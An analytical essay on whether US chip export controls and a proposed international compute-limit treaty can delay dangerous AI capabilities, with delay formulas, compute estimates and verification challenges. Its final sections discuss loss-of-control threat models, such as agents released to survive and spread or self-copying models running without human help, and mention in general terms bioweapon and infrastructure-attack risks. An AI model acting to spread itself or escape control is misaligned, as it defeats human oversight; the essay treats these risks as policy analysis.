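If better algorithms eventually make existing chips sufficient for a dangerous capability, chip controls can only delay a restricted actor from reaching it. A tenfold cut in compute causes a delay of about two years on the slowest common estimate of algorithmic progress, and seven months on the fastest. Most estimates of how far US controls have reduced China's compute imply a smaller cut, and a delay of between one month and a year.

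### Delay, lag and catch-up time

Delay is how much later a rival reaches a capability with the controls than it would have without them. The observed lag is how long after the leader the rival reaches it. If an American model first does something in January and a Chinese model first does it in August, the lag is seven months. The delay is three months if a Chinese developer would have got there in May without the controls, and nine months if it would have got there the previous November, before the American model.

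Researchers can measure the lag between Chinese and American models, but not how much of it chip controls cause. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Some of that gap would exist without any controls, because Chinese laboratories would probably still have bought fewer chips than their American competitors. Brookings attributes their shortage of compute partly to limited capital, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

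A third quantity is catch-up time, or how long the rival would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. To fit both figures, Gan has to assume that 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower has fewer of these ideas left to absorb as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag.

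### The formula

Suppose a rival has effective compute A, which grows by a factor of *G* each year, and needs D for some capability. Without controls, it gets there after ln(D ÷ A) ÷ ln *G* years. A control that divides its compute by *k* raises this to ln(*k* × D ÷ A) ÷ ln *G*. The difference between the two is the delay:

delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *G*

D and A cancel out, so officials can estimate the delay without knowing how much compute a dangerous model takes. They do need to know that to estimate the crossing time. The table gives the delay from a tenfold cut (*k* = 10).

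| Algorithmic progress | Rival's stock stays constant | Rival's stock grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 25 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold a year | 12 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold a year | 7 months | 6 months |

A rival whose stock is growing makes up the shortfall sooner. In the first row, the delay falls by almost half when *G* rises from 3 to 7.5. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *k*, a hundredfold cut delays the rival only twice as long as a tenfold cut.

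The formula applies to a control that removes a fixed proportion of the rival's compute. A ban on new chips removes a growing proportion, because the rival would otherwise have kept adding to its stock. If that stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, a complete ban cuts the growth of the rival's effective compute from 7.5-fold to threefold a year. The rival then waits 1.83 times as long for any given capability (ln 7.5 ÷ ln 3), so the delay is short if the capability was about to arrive. A capability that was one year away arrives 10 months late, and one that was three years away arrives 30 months late. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, the same ban delays them by only 3 and 8 months.

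Even a sudden cut in compute takes time to have its full effect if progress depends on research that builds up over months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months and whose AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Halving the laboratory's research compute delays the second milestone by 4.1 months. If its total compute were not growing, the delay would be 7.5 months.

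*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out the same relationship in reverse. When compute quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original path exactly one year behind with a quarter of the original share of its compute. By that rule, halving the share should cause a six-month delay. The laboratory in the first study is delayed by only 4.1 months because it starts on time and falls behind gradually.

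The formula could also underestimate the delay, because it treats algorithmic progress as independent of the rival's chips. If finding better algorithms requires compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a cut in compute also slows the algorithmic progress that would offset it. But their model leaves out learning from competitors, and a rival that can copy the leader's methods would lose less time.

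### Estimates of how much compute the controls remove

No one can observe a China without export controls, so most estimates start with compute, which the formula then converts into time.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without the controls, so without them the same budget would buy 1.6 times as much. In a comparison by the think tank IFP, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no exports and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200. The US advantage is therefore at least three times as large in the first case.

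Other estimates show how much delay the United States has lost through gaps in the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute through 2025, so stopping them would have divided the total by about 1.5. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that rented American compute could be raising China's total by more than 60 per cent.

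The table converts these figures into months, for three rates of growth in China's effective compute.

| Difference in China's compute | Factor | 3-fold a year | 7.5-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling stopped | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips 60 per cent dearer | 1.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| American cloud rental stopped | 1.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| H200 sales refused, no smuggling | 3 or more | 12 or more | 7 or more | 3 or more |

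These figures are rough. The price estimate assumes that a company can buy as many chips as it wants by paying more, which is doubtful when smugglers have a limited number to sell. The IFP comparison covers a single year's production, so China would see the full difference only after new chips outweighed old ones. The comparison also attributes the whole change to extra chips in China, although some of those chips might otherwise have gone to American buyers.

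The Chinese government also influences what would happen without controls. According to *Where Are They Now*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, because Beijing had not let companies buy them. A US decision to allow sales therefore doesn't guarantee that Chinese developers get the chips. But Beijing's refusal may itself be an effect of the controls, since it might have been more willing to rely on American suppliers if Washington had never blocked sales.

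Copying the leaders' models through distillation reduces the delay further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. It finds that new research and the spread of ideas help both sides, and may even favour the leaders. Distillation mainly helps the follower, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. If distillation made up for a factor of three and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a tenfold cut in compute would delay a rival with a constant stock by 13 months instead of 25.

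### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers often describe chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in AI Frontiers. Zhipu AI chief executive Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Their companies' behaviour supports these statements. In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that demand had brought the company close to the limit of its computing capacity. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Tom's Hardware) relays an account that Moonshot used restricted chips belonging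 to two Chinese firms. In that account, neither firm had enough chips, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across separate data centres.

This evidence shows that the shortage is real but gives little indication of how long it delays new models. Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve customers after it had trained a strong model. Executives may also blame chips for problems with other causes, or hope to persuade Washington to relax its rules. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in badly run data centres. The developers' shortage may therefore be partly a shortage of good chips in well-managed clusters.

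The most specific estimate of delay concerns the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, the first would come at least six months late and the second at least a year late, and the delay would keep growing for as long as the longer interval lasted.

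A complete freeze on new chips makes every wait 1.83 times as long if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only 1.4 times as long if they improve tenfold. The large effect Moonshot expects therefore fits a developer that loses nearly all its new compute while algorithms improve slowly. It might also describe a temporary disruption while the company moves its work to other chips. Moonshot made this forecast before anyone knew how strictly officials would enforce the rule.

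The same article describes a second cause of delay, American developers' safeguards against distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source said that these safeguards were partly responsible for holding it up, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Researchers who later compare Chinese progress before and after November 2026 will find it hard to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that the company says matches models about three or four times its size. A delay in releasing a flagship model therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal delay in capability.

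### Why early results are a poor guide

In July 2025, AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. But by then Chinese developers had lost much less compute than one would expect from the rules. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's success to a large purchase of chips just before the restrictions took effect. Other developers relied on slowed-down, smuggled or rented chips.

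A stockpile of chips delays the effect of controls. Its owner can train the next model almost as it would have without them, and falls behind only when competitors move to clusters larger than the stockpile. Even without a stockpile, the effect is delayed, because a chip refused today would have taken months to install and the model trained on it would have appeared later still. Good Chinese models in 2024 and 2025 are therefore strong evidence that the early controls leaked, but they are only weak evidence about what a strict and lasting denial of chips would do.

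### When the time is worth having

A delay has value only if somebody uses it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a country shouldn't give up regulation to stay ahead, because its lead would last only months before its adversaries had the same dangerous capabilities. This argument is convincing if the government would use those months only to build more powerful systems, but weaker if it would use them to repair vulnerable software, prepare for biological attacks or negotiate with its adversaries.

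The leader could also use the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year of such research cuts the risk of catastrophe at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. A leader that wants to pause for this purpose needs a rival that can't overtake it quickly. The follower in the scenario takes 12 months to catch a halted leader, but would take only 4.4 months with as much compute as the leader, so its shortage of compute lets the leader pause for over seven months longer. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the leader chooses to stop.

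Actors who just need to download a model must wait for a developer to release it, so chip denial delays them only by delaying the first developer to do so. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

AI systems that speed up AI research would make each month of delay matter more. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, developers moving at full speed cover the scale in 18 months, and they cover the second half in the last three. A rival that follows the same path six months later is 0.06 behind when the leader starts. By Gan's equations, it is 0.71 behind when the leader finishes, a gap about 12 times as large.

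But faster research also shortens the delay. If AI raised algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year for both sides, a tenfold cut in a rival's compute would delay the rival by 7 months instead of 25. The control would still reduce the rival's effective compute to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, but it would leave much less time for work that AI can't speed up, such as passing laws or replacing equipment in power stations.

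Automated research could also make the shortage of chips more damaging. The AI Futures Project models a company that gains 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold because experiments still need compute. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

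### Time now and independence later

The case for denying chips is strongest if the decisive period in AI comes soon. The AI Futures Project expects that period in 2027 and 2028, when China will still depend heavily on foreign chips, but accepts that China would be in a strong position if the period came in the 2030s. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues for loosening controls if the decisive period is far away, because they would then mainly shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs.

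*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that such policy comes too late if advanced AI is near, and that if it is far off, whoever benefits more from AI will win. Its author later accepted objections from readers and added that export controls on chips would probably matter after all. Refusing to sell finished chips takes effect faster than building or blocking factories, so it can still matter on a fairly short timeline.

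Jensen Huang's objection that controls speed up Chinese independence is stronger. As Futurum's *Escape Velocity* summarises it, denial works only for a limited time, so the United States gains time now but loses the ability to impose delays later. Suppose that refusing chips holds China back by a year in the late 2020s but makes it self-sufficient in 2032 instead of 2035. The United States would have gained a year but lost three in which it could still have restricted China's supply. That might be worthwhile if AI developed very quickly before 2030, but not if most of the important advances came afterwards.

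The objection fails if the controls don't make China self-sufficient in chips sooner. IFP expects China to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could postpone that self-sufficiency from the early 2030s to the late 2030s. In that case, the controls would delay both Chinese models and Chinese chips.

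## What it would take to hold one limit for everyone

Chip denial delays the actor it targets, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that somebody else trains and releases. To keep a capability out of everyone's reach for decades, governments would need a limit that also binds the leading developers, and they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would set such a limit.

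The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues fear that people would lose control of such a system whichever country built it. They accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, uses it as the model in *The Closing Window*, which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The two works share most of their assumptions, so neither independently confirms the other.

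### The proposed treaty

Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto changes to the rules. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger training runs would be banned. The treaty would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, so that nobody could greatly improve them.

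By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations. Under a limit at that level, people could keep running those models, but even the leading American companies could not train another of that size.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose an amount of compute that they expected to be safe with the algorithms of 2025. Other experts choose very different amounts, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals with strict limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that thousandfold range equals about six years of progress.

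The table matches the treaty's main provisions to the developments that would weaken the limit. The last column gives Barnett's judgement of whether governments could undo each one.

| What weakens the limit | What the treaty does about it | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Moves every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared, monitored site | Difficult to reverse |
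| New chips come from unmonitored factories | Tracks chips from factory to data centre, and halts production that inspectors can't track | Difficult to reverse |
| Monitoring of chip use fails | Switches off chips that inspectors can't check | Reversible |
| Training no longer needs one large site | Restricts research into such methods | Difficult to reverse |
| Algorithms improve | Restricts research and lowers the limits | Almost impossible to reverse |
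| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Sets the limits low enough to prevent it | Almost impossible to reverse |
| States refuse inspection | Denies AI chips to non-members and allows sanctions | Reversible |

Barnett lists 15 such developments and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are better algorithms and new approaches that need far less training compute or get dangerous results from longer inference. A government can't make researchers forget these methods. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing its weights, and releasing a model that can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help.

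Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially speed up the development of a harmful successor. When Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, they thought existing models couldn't yet do this, so inspectors would only have to prevent new training. But METR estimates that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the recent acceleration in AI progress, which makes that assumption doubtful. A treaty signed now might also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify.

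### Why the limit has to fall

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so a limit on training compute meant to block that capability has to fall at the same rate. The largest cluster that owners can run without monitoring has to shrink too, so that a banned training run on it stays impractically slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to a third of that, the cluster would have to shrink to about five H100s for a run of that size to still take two years.

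The table shows what happens if the treaty leaves research free and its first limit has no margin of safety.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit, 3-fold progress a year | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s | 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Training limit, 10-fold progress a year | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ |
| Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s | 16 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

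Within three years, even at the slower rate, a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. A tenfold margin of safety would postpone the problem by only one or two years at these rates.

Governments would also have to change the limit quickly. Under the treaty, a technical body tests newly trained models to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve. Its director can lower the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes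 a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil in which states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If algorithms became ten times more efficient in a year, a limit that was just low enough at one annual meeting would be ten times too high by the next.

Regulators who want a threshold to cover only the most advanced models must instead raise it as those models are trained with more computing power. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, after years of rapid growth in frontier training runs.

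### Limits on research

The treaty restricts research so that the limits don't have to fall so fast. Chip limits alone would not be enough, since even the tight worldwide caps in Barnett's study would have ruled out only about half of the past innovations it examined. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Sudden advances are also part of the reason. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size might give inspectors little warning. Researchers might also find an approach unlike today's neural networks that needs far less compute, in which case limits on training compute would offer little protection.

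The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across separate sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

To enforce these rules, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme but are less confident about one with only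 a few researchers.

These restrictions are probably the weakest part of the treaty. Inspectors can count chips and measure their electricity use, but they have no comparable way to detect a new idea. Barnett adds that rules for human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Finding small clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however low the limit is, and new chips come from only a few factories. But a smaller data centre is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building, and there are many more buildings to check.

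Sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable from outside if nobody tries to hide them, but detection becomes much harder below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The treaty's limit of 16 is over 600 times lower than that. Scher and colleagues expect sites of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. By their calculation, a site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

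For small clusters, governments would have to rely on compulsory declarations, sales records, whistleblowers, and payments to owners who hand over chips. The draft text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but according to its appendix, the smallest ones will probably take until the second year.

Old chips therefore matter much more for this goal than for keeping a rival behind. In response to people who would monitor only new chips, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20 million AI chips they considered might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records.

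### Chips that accumulate during a pause

The treaty lets factories keep making AI chips and owners keep running existing models, so that people can go on using AI. The world's computing power would keep growing while frontier training was paused. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about a hundredfold over those five years. Growth would probably be slower if nobody could use the chips to train larger models, but any country that left the agreement would still have far more computing power than when it joined.

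Gan models how this growth affects an agreement between a leader and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. This leaves the leader less time to discover a violation and respond, so the monitoring needed to deter violations roughly doubles over the two years.

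In Gan's main example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. At the original cost, the agreement lasts about 25 months if both countries commit to the same safety research, but only 11 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up so quickly that the agreement couldn't start at the original cost. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the number of months.

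The treaty would let the United States and China limit chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest expansion. Gan's results suggest they should do so from the beginning. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

A country's promise to stay within the limit may not hold. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow members to use cyberattacks or military force as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. They also considered dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

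### Inspectors and surveillance

Holding everyone to one limit would be much more intrusive than an export control. Foreign inspectors would work inside commercial data centres, officials would track researchers' careers, and military computing sites would need some form of verification.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments already accept similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Private owners would keep their AI chips, and anyone whose chips had to move to a monitored site could use them remotely, as cloud customers do today. This reply is convincing for large data centres but less so for universities and small companies, which would come under monitoring if the limit on cluster size kept falling.

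States might also refuse to admit inspectors, particularly to military sites. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. Satellite images, power infrastructure and chip sales records could reduce the need for physical access. Barnett doesn't expect leaders to accept such inspections today, but thinks they might if the alternative looked like a race to catastrophe.

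START is only a partial precedent, because its inspectors mainly checked missiles and warheads. AI inspectors would also have to find out what a chip is computing without learning military or commercial secrets. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-based mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement and found that the ones a treaty needs most, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall at least 400-fold over the whole period.

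Until such chips exist, the treaty relies on inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The IAEA works to the same standard.

Some critics fear that a government could use this machinery to oppress its own people. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but consider the alternative worse, because a superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, which at present could be between one and ten people. This comparison will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to avoid a speculative danger.

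### The cost of extraordinary measures

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to "extraordinary" government intervention in AI. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The treaty does the first two. It might also do the third, depending on how each country adopted it.

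Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the frontier within months. They therefore expect that a limit on AI would constantly erode, and that governments would respond with ever stricter controls on open-weight models, publications and researchers' movements.

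Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The US government's failed attempt to restrict encryption supports this objection. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, but court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In support of restrictions, Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

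The erosion argument is strongest against a policy that lets the frontier advance while trying to keep others from following. Rivals catch up within months partly because they can learn from better models. The treaty would stop the leaders too, so followers would have no new models to copy. Advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck for training, though a much weaker one for running an existing model.

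The treaty deals less well with another of their objections, that nonproliferation is brittle. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. The treaty guards against such a discovery by restricting research, but those restrictions are the hardest part of it to verify.

Kapoor and Narayanan would instead invest in society's ability to withstand attacks. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually prevail, attackers may have the advantage for a while. The dispute is mostly about how much damage is at stake. If an AI-assisted attack would be damaging but survivable, the treaty is hard to justify. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of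 human extinction would justify it.

### Where export controls fit

Export controls on one country are only a small part of such a system. They reduce the number of chips in places that inspectors might not be able to enter. Barnett also recommends controls on chipmaking equipment, because production is easier to track while only a few countries can make advanced chips. But export controls don't limit anyone's training runs, locate chips already sold or restrict research. They also leave the exporting country's own developers free to train and release whatever they like. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and only three include export controls on AI chips.

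Controls aimed at China could make a global limit harder to reach. If they led China to build its own chip industry sooner, inspectors would have more factories to monitor. The treaty also depends on China's cooperation, and it treats China very differently than current US policy does. The treaty's export controls apply to states outside the coalition. As a founding member, China could normally buy advanced AI chips if inspectors could monitor their use.

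## Which goal fits misuse, great-power rivalry and loss of control

The danger a government wants to prevent determines whether it needs a limit on everyone or only a lead over one rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three threats AI poses to national security: rogue actors such as terrorist groups, rival states, and AI systems that people can no longer control. A fixed-capability goal fits misuse by small groups. A frontier-relative goal fits much of the rivalry between states, though a rival that is far behind may still have all the capability it needs. A limit meant to prevent loss of control has to cover the leader too.

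### Misuse by small groups

How much help a terrorist group needs from an AI model depends on the weapon it wants and the defences it faces, not on how good the world's best model is. A model that can guide a beginner through making and releasing a dangerous virus today may still be able to do so in five years, when it is far behind the frontier.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. They argue that AI could help a similar group design a pathogen, find materials and work out how to spread it. Unlike sarin, a pathogen reproduces, so the group might need only one adequate model and one small release to cause a pandemic.

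The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose that each year one user in ten million tries to make such a weapon with a model's help, and that one attempt in fifty succeeds. With 10,000 users, an attempt would succeed about once every 50,000 years, compared with once every five years with 100 million users. These figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't use the amount of compute that the leader or the rival has.

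Officials would have trouble determining what level of capability is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some leading models without bioweapons safeguards already outperform experts on many virology benchmarks. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner could obtain the materials and do the laboratory work with a model's help. The first model that makes this possible could already exist or be years away.

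Some weapons also take more help to make than others. Copying a known pathogen is probably easier than designing one that resists treatment. "Mirror bacteria", built from mirror-image molecules that immune defences might not recognise, would be very hard to make. A government that could no longer stop people from copying known pathogens would still have reason to keep more advanced capabilities out of reach.

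Many attacks on infrastructure also need only a fixed level of capability. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, operators of critical systems sometimes leave software unpatched for years or even decades, because they can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker who can exploit an old flaw doesn't need a better model when the frontier advances. Hackers could also do lasting damage by making digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

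Relative capability matters more for browsers and other software that is updated often. An attacker has to find and exploit a flaw before the defender fixes it, so the result depends on who has better tools and works faster. An attacker using last year's model may find only flaws that defenders have already fixed.

Compute also limits how many targets an attacker can handle. Epoch AI reported a cost of roughly $1,000 per Firefox release for GLM-5.3. At that rate, a criminal group with $1 million of computing time could prepare attacks on about 1,000 similar releases, while a group with $100,000 could prepare attacks on about 100. That reduction could prevent a great deal of damage, but the same cut would do much less against bioterrorism, where one successful attack may be enough.

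Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments let technology with both peaceful and harmful uses spread widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider the case debatable. They say AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure should be restricted.

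Such a restriction has to cover every potential attacker and every developer who might release a model to them. It also has to last until defences make the capability much less dangerous. Many viruses still have no cure, so developing those defences could take far longer than the few years a chip shortage might delay a well-equipped developer.

### Rivalry between states

Relative strength decides a contest in which two states' systems act against each other, such as a battle between drones or an attack on a defended network. It also matters for economic power, where each side benefits from running more AI workers. Chips help directly in both cases. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers, or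 assign several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker.

But a lead in AI is only part of national power. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model at mathematics while another has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. An army that wants AI-driven drones also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could attack American infrastructure with methods that American systems couldn't detect. Chip controls can reduce the number of copies of AI models China runs, but they don't offset its strength in manufacturing.

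A weaker state may also have enough capability to deter a stronger one. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads and its rival has 3,000. The rival's surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of the smaller arsenal, and its missile defences stop half of the 30 warheads fired back. Fifteen still get through, which should be enough to deter the attack. The rival gains little from a larger arsenal unless it can destroy or intercept a larger share of the 300. Similarly, a country that could shut down its rival's power grid for months might deter an attack even if the rival could do worse in return.

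A lead becomes decisive again if it allows the stronger side to defeat the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI that could track submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence reliable. If an attack destroyed 99 per cent of the 300 warheads and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, fewer than one would get through on average. Hendrycks and colleagues call this dominance a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a sweeping advantage in weapons that would leave opponents' nuclear deterrent intact.

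Some threats that democracies fear from an authoritarian state don't depend on relative strength. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that autocratic states could use AI for repression, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports. A government that wants to monitor its own citizens needs models good enough for that task, and it can do so even if other countries have better ones. A shortage of chips might limit how many people it could watch closely.

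A frontier-relative goal is therefore most useful in contests between the two sides' systems, while the outcome is still undecided. It does little about a threat the rival can already carry out.

### Loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies could come to depend on it so heavily that they can no longer overrule it. Somebody could deliberately release an agent with instructions to survive and spread. Developers could also automate AI research and advance faster than their safeguards.

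Chip controls on one country do little about growing dependence on AI, which comes from many separate decisions to use the faster or cheaper option. A deliberate release resembles other misuse, because one person with a capable enough model could do it. With automated AI research, the main concern is usually the leading developer. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. The developer with the most chips can run the most copies, so it will probably reach this stage first.

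Denying chips to a rival leaves the danger from the leader in place. Suppose a leader and a rival each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing control of a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one of them does is 36 per cent. A ban that permanently stopped the rival would reduce this to 20 per cent. Reducing it further would require the leader to change what it does.

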